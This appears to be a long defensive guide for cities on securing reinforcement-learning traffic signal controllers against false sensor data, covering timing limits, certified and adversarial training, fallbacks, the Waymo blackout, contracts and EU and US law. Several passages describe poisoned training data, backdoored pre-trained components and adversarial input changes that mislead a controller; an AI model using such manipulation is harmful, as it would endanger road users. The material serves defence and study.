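Minimum and maximum green times stop the controller from cutting a phase too short or holding it too long. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026), a simulation study of bus priority, enforces both limits outside the learned policy. The policy requests a phase every four seconds, and a separate phase controller switches only if the timing rules allow it. Each green lasts between 20 and 50 seconds.

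*Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) instead removes forbidden choices before the policy picks one, as Kwesiga and colleagues' filter does. Both methods restrain a policy that works as designed, but checking the final request protects better against a tampered policy, as long as the supplier can't change the check in the same update.

Ordinary limits may still allow a jam. Suppose Mill Cross had two phases, each with a 20-second minimum green, a 50-second maximum and three seconds of yellow. A false queue on the side road could cut the main road's green to 20 seconds in every 76, or 26 per cent of the time, when it needs at least a third. Raising the main road's minimum to 30 seconds would give it 30 in every 86, or 35 per cent, which is just enough to keep its queue stable.

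With more than two phases, the controller could skip the main road and alternate between the others. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, therefore limit how many times in a row a controller may skip a phase or an individual light, as well as how long a light may stay green. They apply these limits as penalties during training, which in simplified form maximises

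reward − λ × (violations − permitted level)

The weight λ rises while the policy breaks the limits too often, so the policy learns to respect them in the traffic it trains on. But nothing stops it from breaking them when false data create an unfamiliar situation. The penalty is also an average over every light at every junction, so in a network of ten junctions with 12 lights each, skipping one light all evening would count as a violation rate of less than 1 per cent.

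Guaranteeing each approach a share of green time is more direct. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) aims to serve each direction in proportion to a weight chosen in advance, but it also relies on training, which can only approximate those proportions. A separate program could enforce the share by adding up each approach's green time over the past few minutes and forcing its phase whenever the total falls too low.

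### What the limits cost in normal traffic

A guarantee sometimes gives green to an empty road. If only 200 vehicles an hour use each main-road lane at Mill Cross late in the evening, the main road needs green for about 11 per cent of the time. A 35 per cent guarantee would reserve another 21 seconds of every 90-second cycle, when traffic from a late film at the retail park may be filling the side road. The city can set a different guarantee for each time of day. It could also release the green whenever the main road's loops detect no cars, but then anyone who falsified the loop data could deprive the main road of its guaranteed green.

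Limiting how fast the plan may change slows an attack. Suppose the main road's green share can fall by at most two percentage points per 90-second cycle. An attacker would need six cycles to push it from 40 to 28 per cent. The share would stay above one third for the first three cycles, giving the city four and a half minutes to notice. The limit would also slow useful changes, so a shift of the same size after a real crash would take nine minutes. Applying the limit only to moves away from the usual split lets the controller return to normal at once.

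Published results contain little evidence of how much these limits reduce performance. Satheesh and Powell's controller beat three other learned methods by 10 to 13 per cent, but that shows the benefit of their training method, not the effect of the limits. A city can measure that effect by running one controller on accurate data with and without the limits. It should record average waiting time and the longest unbroken period in which any approach's average wait exceeds 60 seconds, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) calls maximum starvation.

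### Train the policy to withstand false data

Adversarial training exposes the policy to attacks while it is learning. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a version in which the training program alters the policy's observations to make its worst action more likely, and the policy has to learn to earn a good reward despite this. A policy trained to give less weight to sudden queues may also respond slowly to real ones, so the buyer should test it on accurate data from crashes and large events.

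This training offers no guarantee against a new attack. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) studies certified policies, which are proven to keep the expected reward above a floor as long as nobody changes the inputs by more than a stated amount, called the radius. A larger radius usually means a lower guaranteed reward.

A buyer should convert the certified radius into vehicles. The Cologne controller divides each queue length by 40, so ten fabricated vehicles raise that input by 0.25. A certificate that covered changes of up to 0.05 per input would protect against only two fabricated vehicles per lane.

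*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for certifying policies against corrupted training data. In one test, unrelated to traffic, the researchers altered the rewards in 10 per cent of the recorded training runs. The average reward under this attack was 68.49, and the guaranteed floor, which also covers worse attacks of the same size, was 48.76. When they altered 20 per cent, the average fell by about a tenth, to 60.97, but the floor fell by more than half, to 23.17.

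Another method repairs the data and leaves the control policy unchanged. *MDRC* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise in small steps, to reconstruct traffic readings that a detector has flagged. The original controller then acts on the reconstructed readings. Across seven simulated networks based on real cities, this cut average travel time by 6.77 per cent under attack and by 12.75 per cent when sensors failed.

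The researchers also ran the system for 9.16 hours with physical sensors and a commercial signal controller. It never recommended anything outside the permitted plan and produced a decision in 99.79 per cent of 32,389 control cycles. It produced none in the other 68 or so cycles, so the signal equipment still needs a default action. In the attack simulations, the researchers applied the repair directly to corrupted data, so the results do not cover attacks that a detector misses or harm from "repairing" accurate data after a false alarm. The simulated attackers added noise to the readings or chose small harmful changes. A fabricated queue that looks like ordinary traffic on a busy evening may be harder to remove.

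### A learned planner that resisted the I-SIG attack

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Signal Planning for Resisting Congestion Attack in Green Transportation*, Li, Niu and colleagues replaced I-SIG's planner with learned controllers at four simulated junctions. Each controller uses queue lengths and average delay to set the green times for eight phases. During training, each learns how much weight to give conditions at the other junctions and receives a reward for reducing delay at its own junction and across the area.

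In normal traffic, total delay was 44.24 per cent lower under the learned controllers than under I-SIG's planner. The researchers then added a false late-arriving vehicle at one junction. Under I-SIG's planner, delay there rose by 156.62 per cent and congestion reached a neighbouring junction. Under the learned controllers, delay stayed at about its normal level and was up to 64.33 per cent lower than under I-SIG's planner.

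Much of that 64.33 per cent gap existed before the attack. If both percentages refer to the same traffic, and normal delay under I-SIG's planner is set at 100, the learned controllers' delay would be about 56 with or without the attack, while I-SIG's would rise to about 156. The fairest evidence that the learned controllers resist the attack is therefore that their own delay barely changed.

Even that result covers only one kind of attack, in which a false vehicle exploited I-SIG's late-arrival flaw. A controller that mainly counts queuing vehicles may not have this flaw, but a large false queue could still deceive it, as in Cologne. The researchers did not test this. They should also have checked whether a false queue at one junction disrupts the others, because the controllers use data from several junctions.

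The paper's abstract also wrongly reports a 2.40 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. That percentage matches the increase in vehicles served, and total emissions rose slightly. The error doesn't affect the delay figures, but it is a reason to want the study repeated independently before buying such a system for its security.

### When to switch to the fallback

Switching to a fixed-time plan removes the effect of false live data but also gives up the benefit of accurate data. Suppose an alarm goes off, and the probability of a real attack is p. N is the average wait under the usual controller in normal traffic, A is the wait under attack, and F is the wait under the fallback. Staying with the controller gives an expected wait of pA + (1 − p)N, while switching gives F. Switching is better only if

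p(A − N) > F − N

The left side is the expected harm from the attack, and the right side is the harm from the fallback. Dividing F − N by A − N gives the probability above which the city should switch to the fallback.

| Case | Normal (N) | Under attack (A) | Fallback (F) | Switch if an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cologne, up to 20 false vehicles per lane | 5.3 s | 27.2 s | 38.9 s | Never switch |
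| Cologne, attacker who can change every input | 5.2 s | 56.4 s | 38.9 s | 66% |
| I-SIG, worst single false vehicle | 73.4 | 123.4 | 100 | 53% |
| I-SIG, larger attack by Huang and colleagues | 83.7 | 102.9 | 100 | 85% |

The I-SIG rows set delay without I-SIG at 100 and combine results from separate tests, so they are more useful for illustrating the rule than for predicting delay at a junction. In the first row, the attacked controller still performs better than the fixed-time plan, so switching would not be justified even if an attack were certain. In the other rows, a single alarm would rarely be enough to justify switching, because fewer than 4 per cent of alarms were true in the earlier example of a city with 100 junctions.

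Switching automatically to the fixed-time plan can also help an attacker. The larger Cologne attack added 21.9 seconds to the average wait, whereas the fixed-time plan would add 33.6. If any obviously false report triggered the plan, an attacker would cause more delay by sending one than by avoiding detection.

The city should repeat the comparison for each approach. A fallback that makes everyone wait somewhat longer could still be better if it keeps the main road's queue from backing up into the junction behind.

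#### How well was the fixed-time plan tuned?

The advice never to switch in Cologne depends on the 38.9-second wait, and Saleh and colleagues do not explain how they tuned the plan that produced it. Any plan with an average wait below 27.2 seconds would beat the controller during the larger attack. If a plan averaged 15 seconds, the city should switch once the probability of that attack exceeded 44 per cent.

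Better tuning can make a large difference. In light traffic, a driver who arrives at a random moment waits an average of about r²/(2C), where r is the length of the red and C is that of the whole cycle. If the light is green 40 per cent of the time, the average wait is 16.2 seconds on a 90-second cycle and 10.8 seconds on a 60-second one. Queues add to both waits, and the Cologne study measured waiting differently, so these figures do not show that its plan was bad.

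A fixed-time plan can also be based on false data collected earlier. *Vulnerability of Fixed-Time Control of Signalized Intersections to Cyber-Tampering* (2016) found that an attacker who falsified a few of the sensors used to calculate such a plan could cause severe congestion. The city should calculate the fallback plan from counts it has checked independently and store a protected copy in each roadside cabinet.

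The city also has options between full trust and a fixed-time plan. At Mill Cross, the controller could first ignore vehicle reports and use only the loops and camera. If the camera were also suspect, the controller could guarantee the side road a fixed green and let the loops control the rest. The city should simulate each step in normal traffic, because an untested fallback may cause more delay than the attack.

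### A fallback that failed in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic signals. The blackout showed that a fallback that works for a few taxis can fail when hundreds need it at once, although nobody had attacked the signals or the taxis.

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they can go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff do not drive the car but can signal the safest action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage, but that a surge in requests created a backlog.

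Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars had no notable trouble during the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it manually. A San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing gives the number of manual retrievals as at least 63. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the filing shows that this was the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

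The stops do not measure how much traffic Waymo blocked. Some happened in ordinary queues, and the company says the retrievals included cars parked out of the way. Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the blackout. But according to SFCTA, at least three of its cars directly hindered emergency services, and in one case an ambulance lost 40 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot separate the congestion caused by Waymo's cars from the congestion caused by the dark signals.

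Emergency staff had trouble reaching Waymo too. The Voice of San Francisco reported that they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and that one person spent 53 minutes on hold. It also reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, spread across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

A backlog of requests grows like a queue at a signal. Suppose 70 assistants can each answer one request a minute, and 80 requests arrive each minute, about 14 per cent more than they can handle. After half an hour, 300 cars would be waiting, and the next one would wait more than four minutes. These rates are invented, since Waymo would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, but any operator can do the calculation with its own figures.

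Waymo's main remedy was to reduce its cars' need to send requests to remote staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. At the hearing, a Waymo manager said that cars in such a region would no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Because the blackout notice can now change how a whole fleet behaves, Waymo should check it against the power company's data and what its cars observe.

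The changes do not cover every kind of mass stoppage. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show in San Francisco in July 2026, and that crews had to tow several that had run out of charge. A blackout notice would not have helped, because the problem was a crowd of vehicles rather than dark signals.

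### Give operators an override they can use

An operator override lets a person replace the controller's decisions. It can stop an attack that nobody anticipated, but only if enough people are available to use it. If 100 junctions need attention at once and each takes five minutes, five operators will need 100 minutes, by which time queues could have spilled back across the area.

The city should automate steps that disrupt normal traffic little, such as ignoring a suspect data source and enforcing each approach's guaranteed green. An operator can decide whether to impose a fixed-time plan, which is more disruptive. The operator should be able to apply that plan to a whole district with a single command, after a second person approves it, unless waiting for approval would be dangerous.

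The override also has to work when the main network does not. An article published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that planning for driverless fleets should allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. The same applies to traffic signals. A crew needs a way to select the stored plan at the roadside, and the control room needs a list of the junctions to visit first. Sending police to direct traffic is a last resort, because a large outage can leave more junctions without working signals than there are officers.

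Anyone who steals an operator's account could use the override to cause a jam. Each override command should expire after a set time unless an operator renews it, and the conflict monitor and guaranteed green should stay active throughout. The junction should return to its usual controller only after independent sensors have agreed for several minutes. Otherwise, an attacker could stop and restart the false data to make the junction switch back and forth between its usual controller and the fallback.

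The city can rehearse all this at one junction on a quiet morning, then simulate a district-wide failure at rush hour. The simulation should include the time operators take to notice an alarm, reach the right person and carry out the command.

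## Write security into contracts, legal compliance and incident plans

In April 2025, crossing buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City played AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Intruders had replaced the recordings that tell blind pedestrians when to wait and when to cross. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the crossings' primary functions kept working and that nobody was hurt. But blind pedestrians depend on those recordings, and LFLegal (2025), a disability-rights lawyer's site, called their removal a civil-rights violation.

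AI only supplied the voices and the intruders caused no congestion, but the incident shows how the buttons came to be unprotected. Hernandez's *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password* reports that Caltrans had never changed the manufacturer's passwords on its crossings. Responsibility for the crossings was also divided. According to KTVU's *Hacked crosswalk buttons play spoofed voices of tech billionaires*, Menlo Park said that its own crossings were unaffected and that Caltrans ran the ones with the false messages.

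A 2026 WIRED investigation found that Redwood City had a maintenance contract that required diligence but did not mention digital security. The Daily Dot found from city records that the city council began asking about contractors' responsibilities and equipment updates after the intrusion. Diligence arguably includes changing a factory password without being told, but the contractor could reply that it was hired to keep the buttons working and had done so. A clause that specifies the contractor's security duties settles this question before an intrusion happens.

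The button manufacturer, Polara, later strengthened its password rules, limited login attempts and let cities switch off remote connections, according to Redwood City Pulse. A buyer could have asked for all three measures before paying.

### Clauses a city needs

| Clause | What it should require |
|---|---|
| Security tests before acceptance | The supplier replaces every factory login and passes the city's false-data tests, with a pass mark for each approach. The city holds back the final payment until then. |
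| Signed updates | The equipment rejects unsigned, altered or outdated files. The supplier provides the policy's training history, and the city keeps each approved version. |
| Access to logs | The city can read inputs, decisions, logins and policy versions without the supplier's help. |
| Notice of incidents | The supplier reports a suspected intrusion within 24 hours, including one at another customer that uses the same policy or equipment. |
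| A tested fallback | The supplier cuts the network link during a demonstration, and the signals switch to the stored plan. The city repeats the test every year. |
| A named owner | One job-holder in the city answers for each device, with a deputy for nights and weekends. |

A controller that decides every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day. At one kilobyte each, a year of decisions takes about 3.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so suppliers have little reason to object that logs take up too much space. Privacy is a better reason to limit storage. The city can keep lane totals for a year and delete individual vehicle reports after a few days, provided that staff can stop the deletion as soon as they suspect an attack.

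The notice clause should cover other customers because cities may share the same policy. It should also let the city warn its neighbours without the supplier's permission.

Small cities may lack the bargaining power to get these terms alone, but several could buy together. A contract also can't make up for an owner who neglects their own equipment. If changing the passwords was Caltrans's job, stricter terms for a contractor would not have helped, so the named owner also needs a written list of duties.

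### Does a system that only improves traffic flow count as high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The supplier of a learned signal controller might argue that its product has no safety role because it only shortens queues, while the conflict monitor prevents collisions.

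The law now gives that argument some support. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or making a service more efficient, is exempt unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The supplier's description of the product is therefore not enough to exempt it, and the city also has to consider what would happen on the street if the controller failed.

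The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk, but not an analytics platform that helps to optimise flow without itself triggering changes. The controller at Mill Cross would therefore be high-risk, while a service like Google's Green Light, which sends recommendations to engineers, probably would not be. The Commission also states that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by adding an approval button.

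The Commission's reasoning is harder to apply than its examples. The Commission requires a safety component to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and shortening a queue hardly does that. It also tells assessors to consider any backup that could prevent the harm. The conflict monitor is such a backup for collisions, but it can't prevent a jam from delaying an ambulance. In its example of a traffic-control system that communicates with road users, the Commission lists gridlock and the obstruction of emergency services among the possible results of a malfunction.

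Another inconsistency is that the Commission excludes the analytics platform partly because traffic systems can function without it, while recital 55 of the Act describes safety components as parts that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The same fact could therefore support either including or excluding the platform.

A controller that sets the lights on busy roads probably counts, because its failure can delay emergency vehicles and the Act's override covers failures that endanger health. This is not certain, because the Commission published its draft in May, before the definition changed, and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The firm also reports that the Commission is monitoring proposals to extend the infrastructure category to systems that keep services reliable and running, which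 suggests that the present category does not clearly cover delays that endanger nobody.

The draft adds the condition that a traffic system is high-risk only if the national government has identified its operator as critical under a separate EU directive on resilience. This may exclude many cities, and the same controller could be high-risk in a capital but not in a small town. A critical operator doesn't have to tell suppliers its status. It can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in its contract, and a town that the rules don't cover can do the same.

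AI used solely for cybersecurity is not a safety component. A separate program that only looks for false vehicle reports could therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties even if the controller it protects is subject to them.

### What Article 15 requires, and when

Article 15 of the Act, which the July amendments left unchanged, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. A robust system copes as well as possible with errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, and the article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs.

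The cybersecurity duty covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, protection has to include measures against:

- corrupted training data, such as false traffic counts;
- corrupted pre-trained components, such as a starting model with a backdoor;
- inputs designed to make the model err, which could include small changes to lane counts;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself.

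The wording of Article 15 leaves gaps that a contract should fill. A duty aimed at unauthorised outsiders might not cover an employee or contractor who misuses a valid login. The article also sets no numerical limit on harm. At Mill Cross, the contract could require the system to keep the main road's green share at one third or more during every false-data test.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, normally the company that developed the system. The city is usually a deployer, which must manage risks in daily use and assign competent people to oversee the system. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become responsible for the provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A city that plans to retrain a policy itself should get legal advice first.

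The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for road-traffic systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in service by then normally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, the provider and the public authority must make it comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed. Mill Cross's supplier retrains its policy every year, so the contract should state who decides whether a new version is a significant change and who pays for compliance if it is.

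Technical standards are late too. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), an implementation timeline. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The cybersecurity standard was still a draft, so for now buyers have to write their own tests.

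### What binds a city in the United States?

The federal guidance closest to this subject is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published in December 2025. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, such as signal controllers. The agencies advise owners to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight and a fail-safe, and include AI in incident plans.

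This guidance and the Federal Highway Administration's 2014 advisory on traffic signals are voluntary for cities, but a city can make their recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into the contract. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for a legal duty to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. That duty depends on a final rule from CISA, so a city should check whether the rule is in force and applies to it. Disability law may also limit how long a city can leave an audible crossing signal switched off after an intrusion.

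### Georgia looks for abnormal behaviour

Georgia's transport department is trying to improve security before it automates more of its network. It is already testing AI that looks for crashes, stalled vehicles and wrong-way drivers in traffic camera images. Teague Buchanan, who helps run the department's IT applications, told gHale that the department eventually wants to use automation to coordinate responses across the state instead of one device or corridor at a time. That could speed up its response to a storm, but it would also let one false input or stolen account affect far more roads.

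Georgia Tech's researchers first collected data from the state's networks, then used it to evaluate possible threats and build a model that demonstrates how to detect one class of irregularity. They are also studying the programmable logic controllers that receive sensor readings and operate equipment such as the gates on reversible lanes. Traffic in these lanes changes direction at different times of day, so a false "lane clear" reading could cause a head-on collision as well as a jam.

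The detection work is a proof of concept, so it does not yet show how many attacks the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Other road authorities can follow the same order of work now, first mapping the connected equipment and then studying the most dangerous functions in detail.

### A plan for suspected false data

The first reports of the altered crossing messages appeared on a Saturday, and Redwood City had disabled them by Sunday. Staff may have much less time to respond to a signal attack. In the earlier capacity example, a queue could reach the junction behind it in about 11 minutes, so the person on duty needs authority to act without waiting for a meeting.

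Suppose Mill Cross has added a detector loop near the side road's stop line. At 5.10 on a Friday afternoon, the camera keeps reporting a queue of 20 cars, but the loop counts only three cars leaving during each long green light.

1. **Preserve the logs.** The system should automatically copy the camera's counts, vehicle reports, signal decisions, logins and policy version to storage that the suspect equipment cannot alter. Staff should not restart anything before the copy is complete, because a restart may erase evidence, but they should not delay the next two steps for it.

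2. **Isolate the input.** The operator tells the controller to ignore the camera, while leaving the camera running for investigators. If the green times return to normal, the camera was probably the source. If they don't, the operator checks the vehicle reports next, then the controller itself.

3. **Choose the fallback.** At Mill Cross, the operator starts with the partial fallback described earlier, a fixed green for the side road. The incident plan should set out in advance when to move to a full fixed-time plan.

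4. **Protect emergency routes.** The control room needs a list of routes to hospitals and fire stations, with places where it can hold traffic back before the road ahead fills. Ambulance priority stays on unless the priority requests are themselves suspect. In that case, ambulance dispatchers phone the control room and an operator sets the lights. If isolating an input silences an audible crossing, the city sends someone to help pedestrians there.

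5. **Tell neighbouring operators.** The duty officer calls the state road authority, nearby cities, bus and ambulance services, and the supplier. The message should give the place, the start time, the equipment involved and what remains unconfirmed. Neighbours may already have jams that their own accurate data cannot explain, as at the three other junctions in Ann Arbor. The phone list should include direct numbers for navigation and taxi companies, and someone should test them every few months.

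6. **Restore in stages.** Staff first find and close the way in, change any exposed logins and compare the running policy with the approved copy. If the controller was still learning during the incident, they reinstall the approved version. The controller then receives the camera feed for a day without using it to set the lights, so that staff can compare its choices with the loop counts. If they agree, the city reconnects the camera on a quiet morning and watches the next rush hour before restoring other junctions that use the same equipment.
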